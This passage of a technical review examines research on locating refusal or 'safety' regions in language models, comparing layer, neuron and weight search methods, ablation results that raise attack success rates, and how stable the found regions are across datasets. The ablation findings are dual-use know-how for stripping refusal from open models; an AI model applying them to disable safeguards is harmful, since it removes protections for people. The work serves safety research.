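$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^+(\alpha)-c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

If strengthening a layer by 10 percent gives 300 refusals and weakening it by 10 percent gives 200, the layer scores 1,000. The highest-scoring layer is called "safety-sensitive".

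| Source | Model | Layers, counted from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 2–6 |
| Wei Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4–6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0–9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0–15 |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Qwen pair, Llama 3.1 pair | 8–11 |
| Hao Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 |
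| Hao Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | mostly deep layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-7B | mostly the first and last layers |

The blocks from the safety-layer method, such as 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, fall between the early and middle results.

The studies disagree partly because they searched different layers. Hao Li and colleagues started at layer 11, on the assumption that earlier layers do not represent safety, so their method could not have returned an early layer. It also always returns exactly one layer, even if several matter. As a further check, they used each layer's vectors to pick out training examples that weaken refusal. Layer 13 of Llama 3 again worked best, but they tested only layers 11 to 31.

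Testing for refusal by removing whole layers probably biases the results towards early layers. Wei Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some early layers are also needed to interpret the prompt, so a model without them might answer a harmful request because it can no longer identify its subject. They limited this problem by having GPT-4 judge the answers, so that confused or irrelevant ones didn't count as successes. A model must still interpret most of a request correctly to give a usable answer.

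In their editing experiments, changing a middle layer strengthened refusal almost as much as changing an early one. They retrained single layers of Mistral-7B to produce refusals, then attacked the model with PAIR, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request. The ASR fell from 85 percent to 12 percent after they edited layer 4 and to 19 percent after layer 13, but only to 78 percent after layer 26. However, the layers where training can strengthen refusal may not be the ones where the original model produces it.

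Chen's score has the opposite bias, because a neuron's activation also reflects the changes in every earlier layer, and deep neurons have the most earlier layers. Chen and colleagues also trained and searched only the MLPs, so their results provide no evidence about attention.

### Recognising harm and writing the refusal

The results for attention and for the MLP may both be right if they describe different stages of refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* points out that an MLP neuron works on one token at a time, so it can't compare tokens. It could respond to the word "bomb", but whether the user wants to build one or read about its history depends on other words. Only attention can bring that information together, and the MLP can then turn it into a refusal.

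*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tested this division of labour and found evidence for a pathway in which attention detects harm and the MLPs produce the refusal. Post-training strengthened the second step without consistently making harm easier to detect in the model's internal activity. When the researchers interfered with attention, restoring the later MLPs blocked part of the effect, as expected if attention acts partly through them.

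This would explain why the methods disagree. SafeNeuron's scores are based only on the request, so it should mainly find the parts that recognise harm. Swapping weights shows only what differs between an aligned model and an unaligned one. If the unaligned model already recognises harm, copying the aligned model's attention adds little, and most of the difference lies in the MLPs. Wei and colleagues' tests of individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat also suggest that recognition is widespread. A simple classifier using a single head could tell harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95 percent accuracy for about half of the 1,024 heads, and at least 78 percent for every head.

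The explanation works less well for depth. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* finds the strongest writing in late layers and at the start of the answer. This fits the Qwen pair, where the second half of the model transferred more refusals than the first, but in the Llama pair the second half transferred almost none.

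## Removing a region to test whether it controls refusal

The search methods place the safety region in different parts of the model, so we test a proposed region by removing it and seeing whether the model still refuses. If the region controls refusal and little else, the model should start answering harmful requests but do about as well as before on other tasks. Removing an equally large random set of parameters should change neither refusal nor performance on other tasks. This comparison is needed because deleting enough parameters of any kind eventually breaks refusal.

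### Removing weights from Llama 2

Wei and colleagues removed candidate regions from Llama-2-7B-chat and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful instructions in three ways. They gave the model the plain instructions, added an adversarial suffix, or sampled five answers to each instruction and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer lacked a refusal phrase.

Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, by either SNIP or Wanda, ended refusal completely, but it also cut average accuracy on the six language tasks from 58 percent to about 35 percent. Random guessing would score about 37.5 percent, because three of the tasks have two possible answers and the other three usually have four. The model had lost practically all the ability these tasks measure, so it is unsurprising that it also stopped refusing. Wei and colleagues likewise suggest that removing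 these weights damages the model's ability to write grammatical text, which in turn undermines its refusals.

Excluding the top utility weights from the region before removing it gave a much better result. The remaining region was less than 3 percent of the weights, and removing it brought the ASR close to 100 percent on all three measures while leaving accuracy above 50 percent.

That floor of 50 percent is lenient. The intact model scores about 20 points above guessing, and the removal that gave an ASR of 92 percent on direct requests left accuracy at 51 percent, cutting that margin by about a third. The tasks also only compare the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers, so a model could keep its score and still write broken sentences.

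ActSVD, which removes directions instead of single weights, gives stronger evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability. With the utility directions protected, it raised the ASR on direct requests to 71 percent and left accuracy at 58 percent, the same as in the intact model. The two were harder to separate in the 13-billion-parameter model. The versions that kept accuracy at 60 percent or more raised the ASR on direct requests to only 30 to 41 percent, and the version that raised the ASR to 91 percent cut accuracy to 52 percent.

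Wei and colleagues also removed the attention heads whose activity best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions, up to 300 of the model's 1,024. At equal accuracy, this always weakened refusal less than removing the utility-isolated weights did. This suggests that a head can carry information about harm without being needed for refusal.

The last test removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, and this time Wei and colleagues included a random comparison. Removing a random 10 percent of the weights pushed accuracy below 50 percent and noticeably weakened refusal. Removing the lowest-scoring weights did far less damage, and the ASR on direct requests stayed near zero even with about half of all weights gone. Resistance to the repeated-sampling attack improved slightly, but in the larger model it improved only with SNIP scores and got worse with Wanda scores. The test is good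 evidence that weights with low scores matter little for refusal.

### Removing neurons from three models

Zhao and colleagues ran all parts of the test on three models. They averaged the ASR over three sets of harmful requests, and averaged ability scores over a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and a school mathematics test (GSM8K). All figures are percentages.

| Model | ASR, intact | ASR, random neurons removed | ASR, safety neurons removed | Ability, intact | Ability, random neurons removed | Ability, safety neurons removed |
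|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

The ASR rose much more in Llama 2 than in Mistral, mainly because Mistral already answered over a third of the requests. The models lost similar shares of their original refusals, 87 percent in Llama 2 and 79 percent in the other two.

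The mathematics problems are the most useful test of ability because the model has to write out a solution. Llama 3 solved 75.9 percent of them when intact, 73.6 percent without the random neurons and 72.4 percent without the safety neurons. It could therefore still write coherent text after losing the safety neurons, although its responses to harmful requests in particular could still be incoherent.

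As Zhao and colleagues removed more neurons, the ASR stayed low at first and then jumped. They describe the safety mechanism as resilient but breakable, which might mean that the remaining neurons make up for the first losses. But the ASR could also jump without the remaining neurons compensating. If each neuron adds a little to a signal and the model refuses whenever the signal passes a threshold, removing neurons has no visible effect until the signal falls below that threshold.

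### Restoring safety by copying activations

Setting parameters to zero can break a behaviour just by putting the model into a state that never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running the test in reverse. While the version without safety training answered harmful prompts, they ran the safety-trained version on the same text at every token and copied the activations of 20,000 MLP neurons, about 5 percent of the total, into the version without safety training. They had used the same copying method to choose those neurons.

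A separate model trained to judge safety scored the answers, with lower scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores on two sets of harmful prompts. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the share of the gap between the two versions' scores that copying the activations closed.

| Model | Prompts | Before safety training | With copied activations | After safety training | Gap closed |
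|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma-7B | BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma-7B | HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report restoring about 90 percent of safety. That figure fits the BeaverTails prompts, which they used to choose the number of neurons, better than it fits HarmBench, where they closed 71 to 82 percent of the gap. The HarmBench result still shows that the effect isn't limited to one set of prompts. The models' ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text hardly changed. Copying the activations of random neurons, with each layer's count matched to that of the safety neurons, had no effect on safety, and the safety gain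 shrank quickly when they copied 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking.

The test shows that these neurons can carry safe behaviour into a model that lacks it, but not that they produce that behaviour on their own. The copied activations come from a complete run of the safety-trained model, so they also reflect whatever its other neurons contributed. If neurons outside the set detect that a request is harmful and pass that signal to neurons in the set, copying the activations transfers the signal too.

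Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ran a similar test within a single model, Qwen3-4B. They recorded the activations of 50 MLP neurons while the model read a harmful prompt, then copied them into its processing of a harmless one. The model then refused all six harmless prompts they tried.

### When a missing refusal is not a harmful answer

Both removal studies measure the attack success rate (ASR) by phrase matching. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that this method counts even an answer of "####" as a successful attack.

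Suppose an ablated model responds to 100 requests with 40 harmful answers, 30 garbled ones, 20 warnings in unusual wording and 10 standard refusals. Phrase matching would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 90 percent, but only 40 percent of the responses would be harmful.

Sampling several answers makes the error larger. If a damaged model garbles 30 percent of its answers and refuses in the rest, its ASR from single answers is 30 percent. With five independent samples, the chance that at least one is garbled is $1-0.7^5$, or 83 percent. Occasional breakdowns can therefore greatly raise the score on the repeated-sampling measure of Wei and colleagues.

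The opposite error is also possible. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) report that strong steering, which alters the running vector, made some models produce degenerate text. Their keyword classifier labelled much of it as refusal.

Even when its answers are coherent, a model can drop its standard refusal and still not help. When Liu and colleagues switched off their 50 neurons, 57 percent of the answers to 520 harmful prompts changed from a formulaic refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 18 percent became hedged or unclear. Only three answers contained harmful help, and all three included disclaimers. In a smaller test, however, they generated just the first 60 tokens of each answer and counted 12 of 14 refusals as having turned into compliance. The two tests used different prompts but the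 same model and kind of intervention, and only the smaller one made removing these neurons look like an almost total loss of safety.

Herring and colleagues found a milder version of the same gap. Switching off a small set of MLP neurons cut the refusal rate by more than half in six of eight models. But the harmfulness of the answers, as scored by another language model, rose by an average of only 6 percent for the Llama models and 31 percent for the Qwen models.

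These results show that a high ASR from phrase matching can't rule out the possibility that a region controls only the wording of refusals. They come from other sets of neurons, so they don't show that this is true of the regions found by Wei and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues. The removal studies are strong evidence that the standard refusals disappear, but weaker evidence about how much harmful help replaces them. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their judge rates the content of the answer. Its scores also agreed fairly well with GPT-4's ratings, with a correlation of −0.77 (negative because GPT-4 gave higher scores to safer answers).

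### Random sets that are too easy to beat

The random neurons that Zhao and colleagues removed match the safety neurons in number but not in location or strength. Their method selects neurons with large effects, and in Llama 2 most of these are in self-attention. Randomly chosen neurons mostly have weaker effects and are spread over the whole model. The comparison therefore shows only that removing a random half percent of the neurons doesn't break refusal, which most people would have expected.

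Chen and colleagues drew their random neurons from the same layers as the neurons they were testing, as did Liu and colleagues, which makes the test harder to pass. Removing the 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues identified reduced the model's preference for refusal words over agreeing ones by 64 percent, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Even this control doesn't account for activation strength, since the random neurons may hardly have been active.

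*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows how to control for strength when removing features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activity. It compares removing the selected features with removing random sets of the same size, with similar average strength and frequency of activation. In one task, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing the matched random sets left it at 93.6 percent on average.

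The most informative control for a safety region would be to remove neurons that have equally large effects on harmless requests. If removing those also ended refusal, the result would give no reason to single out the proposed region as the safety region. The ability tests partly make up for the lack of this control, because removing neurons that all text depends on should lower the mathematics score. But they can't detect neurons that help the model follow instructions without contributing to knowledge or arithmetic.

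Wei and colleagues used random removal only when testing the lowest-scoring weights. In their main test, they compared candidate regions with one another. This shows that some regions separate refusal from ability better than others, but not how much damage removing a random set of the same size would do.

### Different tests for different methods

The three studies also test their regions in different ways, so their results don't show which method finds the best one.

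| | Wei and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | set weights to zero | set rows and columns to zero | copy activations from a safety-trained model |
| Harmful requests | 100 from one collection | three collections | 200 from each of four collections |
| Measure of safety | refusal phrases | refusal phrases | rating by a trained model |
| Measure of ability | six multiple-choice tasks | general knowledge and school mathematics | prediction of Wikipedia text |
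| Random comparison | only for the lowest-scoring weights | same number of neurons | same number in each layer |

Both removal studies tested Llama-2-7B-chat. SafeNeuron looks better on that model, because removing its region lowered average ability by 1.7 points, while removing the SNIP region that gave an ASR of 92 percent lowered accuracy by 7 points. But SafeNeuron's loss was larger in mathematics, where the score fell by about an eighth, from 24.8 to 21.9 percent. Removing random neurons caused most of the same drop, lowering the score to 22.7 percent. The two regions weren't tested on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the methods comes from the tests.

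Li and colleagues ran SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron on several of the same models, but they compared how much the regions overlapped between datasets, not the effects of removing them. A fair comparison would remove regions of matched size from the same model and use the same harmful requests, ability tests and judge to evaluate the answers.

### What a region proves by passing

Removing a region can end refusal and leave the model's other abilities intact even if refusal also depends on parameters elsewhere. Suppose one group of parameters detects harm, a second triggers refusal and a third produces the wording. Removing any of the three would stop the refusals, so three regions with no parameters in common could all pass this test.

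In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of components large enough to control refusal in four models, where a component is a whole attention part or a whole MLP. They removed only the part of a component's output that lies along the refusal direction, rather than deleting the component. Removing this part from 28 to 48 percent of the components before a chosen layer had 88 to 101 percent of the effect of removing it from the full running vector at that layer.

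Siu and colleagues then tested the components that the search had left out. Intervening on these produced almost no harmful answers in Gemma 2 (1.6 percent ASR) and Phi-4-mini (3.3 percent). The ASR was higher in Mistral (17.8 percent) and Qwen3 (34.6 percent), so the excluded components in those models also carried some of the refusal signal. The search also returned different sets when it chose at random between components that seemed equally dispensable, though these sets shared a core of 8 to 12 components. Siu and colleagues therefore claim only that a set is sufficient, not that it is the smallest or the only one.

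Backup mechanisms make removal tests even harder to interpret. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found features that stay inactive while a model refuses normally and become active only after an intervention suppresses other features. If such a backup takes over when a region is removed, the model keeps refusing, and the test fails to identify the region even though that region normally produces the refusals. If removing a region does end refusal, either the model had no working backup or the region included the backup too.

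A region that passes the test is therefore more useful to someone who wants to break refusal than to someone who wants to protect it. Removing that one region is enough to break refusal, but a developer who freezes it still leaves the other parameters that refusal depends on free to change.

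## Repeating the search on other datasets and models

A region can pass a removal test even if other harmful requests would have led the same method to a different region. In a comparison published in July 2026 at the language-processing conference ACL, Zongmin Li and colleagues ran each search method ten times on the same model, changing only the harmful requests, and measured how much the ten regions had in common. They wanted to know whether the common part stops shrinking as they add datasets, and how much it depends on what the requests are about.

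### Ten datasets for each method

One of the ten datasets comes from the method's original paper. Li and colleagues sampled the other nine, in the same size and format, from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public collection they also used to repeat the safety-layer search. All ten mix several kinds of harm. For SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron, they sampled only from questions in the highest severity class.

| Method | Source of the original dataset | Examples per dataset | Models |
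|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Wanda | AdvBench, with short refusals | 128 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| SafeNeuron | training data for Circuit Breakers, a defence against attacks on refusal | 200 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| NLSR | PKU-SafeRLHF, test portion | 2,000 | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B |

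The comparison kept the original settings and added models, mainly Qwen2.5, so that the methods would be tested on similar models. The safety-layer method never returned a definite block of layers, so it has no intersection over union (IoU) score.

They ran each method once on the harmless instructions that Wei and colleagues had filtered from Alpaca, and subtracted the resulting utility region from all ten regions. Using a single utility dataset keeps the comparison simple, but it does not show how much the utility region would change with other harmless text.

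The design mostly tests robustness to resampling, because nine of the ten datasets come from one collection. Only the original dataset has a different source, and for NLSR even that dataset comes from PKU-SafeRLHF. A method that finds a fixed part of the model should do well on this test.

### How NLSR selects weights in an adapter

NLSR searches the LoRA adapter, the set of matrices that fine-tuning adds to a model. The adapter in effect replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, while $W$ stays frozen. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, $A$ reduces an input of several thousand numbers to 128, and $B$ expands those 128 to the size of the output.

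The search has three steps. Yi and colleagues start with an adapter that has had only supervised fine-tuning, with weights $W_0$, and train it further with preference learning, which gives $W_a$. They assume that the second round of training made the model safer, and they extend the change in the same direction:

$$W_e=W_a+\beta\,(W_a-W_0)$$

They use $\beta=0.9$. If preference learning moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14, the strengthened adapter has 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.176.

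Next, they run refusals through the strengthened adapter and apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix's output, much as ActSVD does. They keep the strongest 20 percent of the directions and project the matrix onto them. Finally, they select the 20 percent of weights that are largest in the projected matrix.

Yi and colleagues also checked whether different methods agree by running SNIP, Wanda and their own method on the strengthened adapter. The selections overlapped by more than 60 percent in every layer, which they take as a reason for confidence in such searches. However, each selection contained about 30 percent of the weights, so unrelated selections would already overlap by about 30 percent. All three scores also depend on the size of the weight, which would produce some agreement whether or not large weights matter for refusal. Comparing methods can't show whether any one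 of them would select the same weights with other data.

### How much the ten regions overlap

The table gives the IoU of all ten regions together. SNIP and Wanda have ranges because Li and colleagues tried several cutoffs.

| Method | Model | IoU | IoU after removing utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| SNIP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.28–0.42 | 0.15–0.24 |
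| SNIP | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.30–0.42 | 0.20–0.26 |
| SNIP | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.35–0.46 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Wanda | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Wanda | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.55–0.70 | 0.25–0.33 |
| Wanda | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.56–0.69 | 0.28–0.37 |
| Wanda | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.57–0.69 | 0.26–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
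| SafeNeuron | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Before the subtraction, SafeNeuron is about as stable as Wanda and clearly more stable than SNIP. Afterwards it is mostly less stable than SNIP. The size of the drop puts a lower limit on how much of the common part also serves utility. Let $C$ be the components that all ten regions share, $T$ the components that appear in at least one region, and $U$ the utility region. Subtracting $U$ can't make $T$ larger, so

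$$\frac{|C\setminus U|}{|C|}\le\frac{\text{IoU after}}{\text{IoU before}}$$

For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ratio on the right is 0.16/0.62, or 0.26, so at least 74 percent of the neurons that all ten searches found are also among the top neurons for harmless instructions. This lower bound is 67 to 71 percent on the other three models. Most of the neurons that SafeNeuron reliably finds therefore seem to process instructions of any kind. For weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with both cutoffs at 1 percent, the lower bound is 46 percent with Wanda and 31 percent with SNIP.

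Wanda may be stable partly because it uses only the response tokens here, and these differ little between datasets. Li and colleagues describe the refusals in these datasets as largely alike in meaning. SNIP's scores also depend on the requests, which change with the dataset, so they can vary more.

The figure of 0.01 for NLSR on Mistral stands out. Li and colleagues take it as a sign of strong dependence on the dataset but don't explain why Mistral differs so much from the other two models. One possible reason lies in the adapter. For any invertible matrix $M$,

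$$BA=(BM)(M^{-1}A)$$

so two adapters can change the model in exactly the same way with different numbers in $A$ and $B$. If each dataset led to a separately trained adapter, the selected positions could differ even though the adapters did the same thing. In that case a low IoU would partly reflect how training happened to arrange the adapter.

### Larger regions agree better

With SNIP and Wanda, the IoU rises steadily with $q$, the share of weights that enters the region. These are the values before subtraction:

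| $q$ | SNIP, Llama 2 7B | SNIP, Llama 2 13B | Wanda, Llama 2 7B | Wanda, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 3% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 6% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 9% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A likely reason for the rise in IoU is that a weight's rank shifts somewhat from one dataset to another. A weight in the top 0.5 percent on one dataset and the top 3 percent on another is outside the common part at $q=1$ but inside it at $q=5$. A looser cutoff has its own borderline weights, but they evidently make up a smaller share of the region. The IoU must reach 1 at 100 percent, where every region contains the whole model, but chance doesn't explain the rise at these small values. Ten random selections of 9 percent would share, on average,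 less than one weight in all of Llama-2-7B.

The random variation in these figures is small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. Wei and colleagues drew a new sample from their source for each search, so Li and colleagues drew five versions of the original dataset and averaged the results. The variation would probably have been larger if they had also redrawn the other nine datasets.

After subtraction, the IoU depends on both cutoffs. For SNIP on the 7-billion-parameter model with $q$ at 1 percent, the IoU falls from 0.20 to 0.17 as $p$, the share of top utility weights to remove, rises from 1 to 9 percent. It increases from 0.20 to 0.24 when both cutoffs rise together from 1 to 6 percent.

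A fair comparison between methods should therefore account for the size of the region. Wanda still does better than SNIP on this basis, since it scores higher at 1 percent than SNIP does at 9 percent. NLSR looks worse, because it selects 20 percent of the adapter's weights but reaches only 0.45 at best.

### Which dataset comes last

Li and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time to see whether the overlap would level off. Their main example is SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after removing utility. When they started with the original dataset and then added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, the last sample lowered the IoU by only 3.3 percent, so the overlap seemed to have nearly levelled off. But when they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7 percent. They conclude that the overlap doesn't converge.

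The order can't change the final value, which is 0.19 either way. It only changes the path, and the reported percentages let us work out the value just before the last step:

| Added last | IoU of the first nine regions | IoU of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| a PKU-SafeRLHF sample | about 0.20 | 0.19 |
| the original dataset | about 0.25 | 0.19 |

The small last step in the first row means only that the final sample resembles the eight before it. We can infer little from it about a dataset from another source, so a flattening curve is weak evidence of a stable region unless the datasets differ.

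The IoU of 0.25 is more surprising because the samples all came from one collection. Drawing different samples from the same source lowered the IoU from 1 to 0.25, and changing the source lowered it further to 0.19. Most of the disagreement therefore can't come from the original dataset being unusual.

This result is hard to reconcile with one from Zhao and colleagues, who developed SafeNeuron. They found that going from 200 to 800 requests hardly changed the region in the same model. Any neuron that is active for all 800 requests is also active for every smaller sample of them, so separate samples of 200 should give nearly the same region unless some samples keep many neurons that the full set would exclude. The two results came from different requests, and the PKU-SafeRLHF questions may be more varied. The subtraction also magnifies small differences, because it removes most of what the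 regions share.

To measure how similar the datasets are, Li and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns each request into a vector representing its meaning. They averaged the vectors in each dataset and computed the cosine similarity of the averages. The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples had similarities close to 1 with one another, while the original dataset differed slightly from them. Its region also overlapped less with theirs, and its IoU with each of the nine was at least 0.10 below the IoU of any pair among the nine.

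Two datasets can have a similarity close to 1 and still produce different SafeNeuron regions. The similarity is based on averages over 200 requests, which two or three unusual requests hardly change, but those few can remove many neurons from the region.

### Datasets about one kind of harm

Mixed datasets can hide an effect of subject matter, so Li and colleagues also built datasets on a single kind of harm each. For SNIP and Wanda they made five, on cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence, with 128 examples each. SafeNeuron needs 200 requests per dataset, and the highest severity class didn't contain enough, so they added the second-highest class. This gave them twelve datasets, on subjects as different as copyright and physical harm. They left out NLSR for lack of data.

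For each pair of datasets, they compared the similarity of the requests with the IoU of the regions. The Pearson correlation $r$ between these numbers is 1 if IoU rises linearly with similarity and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Method | Model | Pairs | $r$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
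| Wanda | both | 10 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |
| SafeNeuron | several | 66 | 0.12–0.28 | 0.02 for $r$ = 0.28 |

With SNIP and Wanda, datasets about similar subjects tend to produce similar regions, but this relation is weak for SafeNeuron. Li and colleagues suggest that SNIP and Wanda are more sensitive to the meaning of the requests, whereas SafeNeuron may depend more on the model's internal patterns.

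The evidence for this is weak. Five categories give only ten pairs, so a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level. None of the SNIP results on the smaller Llama model reach that. Even the significant p-values are probably too low, because the pairs aren't independent. Each category appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual category could produce much of the correlation. A test that shuffles the five category labels would account for this overlap, but there are only 120 ways to arrange them, so its p-value couldn't be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008.

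SafeNeuron has more pairs, so a correlation of about 0.24 is enough for significance. Its highest correlation is significant, but its lowest is not. It is also difficult to compare with the other two methods because its datasets cover different subjects and a wider range of severity.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that a method depends strongly on the data. Suppose one method's IoU rises linearly with similarity from 0.70 to 0.72, while another's varies between 0.2 and 0.6 for unrelated reasons. The correlation is 1 for the stable method and near 0 for the unstable one. Wanda has the highest correlations and the highest overlap, so its regions may follow the subject closely while changing relatively little. SafeNeuron's region could depend heavily on the data despite its low correlation, if the dependence comes from a few odd requests rather than the overall subject.

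### Stability on different models

No model gives stable regions with every method. Of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the highest overlap with SNIP and the lowest with SafeNeuron, while Wanda's results are nearly the same on all four. The two sizes of Llama 2 differ by at most 0.02 at any cutoff before subtraction. That is one comparison within one model family, and Li and colleagues leave the effect of model size to future work.

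SafeNeuron's results may differ between models because its quotas are fixed. Selecting 2,000 neurons per MLP matrix covers 18 percent of the positions in Llama 2 but 14 percent in Llama 3 and Mistral. In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues count 1,060,864 gate and up rows in Qwen2.5-7B, or 18,944 per matrix, so the quota covers only 11 percent there. The IoU before subtraction falls with this percentage, from 0.62 on Llama 2 to 0.58 on Llama 3, 0.57 on Mistral and 0.48 on Qwen. This fits the pattern in SNIP and Wanda, where stricter cutoffs lower the overlap. Four models are too few to confirm the explanation, but selecting the same percentage on every model would be an easy way to test it.

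All these figures answer the question of whether a method is equally stable on each model. They don't tell us whether it finds corresponding parts in different models. IoU compares positions, and a position in one model has no natural counterpart in another. The numbering of MLP neurons is arbitrary, because reordering them leaves the output unchanged. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the positions, then

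$$W_{\text{down}}P^{\top}\big(\text{SiLU}(PW_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(PW_{\text{up}}x)\big)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big)$$

Suppose refusal depends on neurons 3 and 7 in one model, and on neurons 12 and 40 in a copy whose neurons have been reordered. The two models behave identically, but the IoU of their regions is 0. Llama and Mistral could also refuse through similar computations even if their regions have no positions in common. Testing this would require matching neurons by what they do, for example by how they respond to the same requests.

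Positions can be compared between models fine-tuned from the same base. Chen and colleagues repeated both stages of their training with five random seeds and searched each resulting pair of models. More than 95 percent of the safety neurons were the same from one run to another, which for two regions of equal size is an IoU of about 0.9. Every run used the same training data, so this shows that the result depends little on the random seed, but it doesn't test whether a different dataset would lead to the same neurons.

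In another experiment, closer to a change of data, they trained one version of a model on preferences for harmless answers and another on preferences for helpful ones. The two versions shared about 15,000 key neurons. If both sets had the usual 20,000 neurons, the IoU was 0.6. A region can therefore be very stable without being specific to safety.

### A search with much higher agreement

As of early December 2026, the developers of the four methods do not seem to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the whole comparison. The closest thing to a contrary result is in *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a mean IoU of 0.90 between neuron sets from two collections of harmful requests.

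Their method trains a linear classifier on each MLP matrix to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using each neuron's highest activation over the tokens of a request. A neuron joins the set if its classifier weight is positive and, in the main setting, more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. They tested ten text models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The IoU between the neuron sets found on different datasets ranged from 0.84 on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.95 on Llama-3.2-3B.

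Part of the contrast arises because one study compared two regions, while Li and colleagues compared ten. Suppose a model has a fixed set of safety neurons and each search finds a random 95 percent of them. Two searches would then have an IoU of about 0.90. Ten would have an IoU of $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, which is close to SafeNeuron's figures before subtraction. So the two studies disagree less than they appear to, although this doesn't explain the low values for SNIP or for utility-isolated regions.

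Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless requests in both searches. These were reasoning questions, which differ from harmful requests in more than harmfulness. For example, a neuron that responds to the style or subject of ordinary questions about crime could distinguish both harmful collections from the reasoning questions, so both searches could select it.

Their own test with random seeds gives a further reason for caution. Training the classifier again on the same data with a different seed gave a mean IoU of only 0.77, and 0.63 on Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the seed thus altered the selection more than changing the harmful requests did. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute this to redundant neurons and neurons near the threshold. The objection to such classifiers that Zhao and colleagues raise in *Tripwire*, that too few requests leave the weights undetermined, offers a related explanation.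 In plain gradient descent, training only adds multiples of the recorded activations $a_n$ to the random starting weights:

$$w=w_{\text{start}}+\sum_n c_n\,a_n$$

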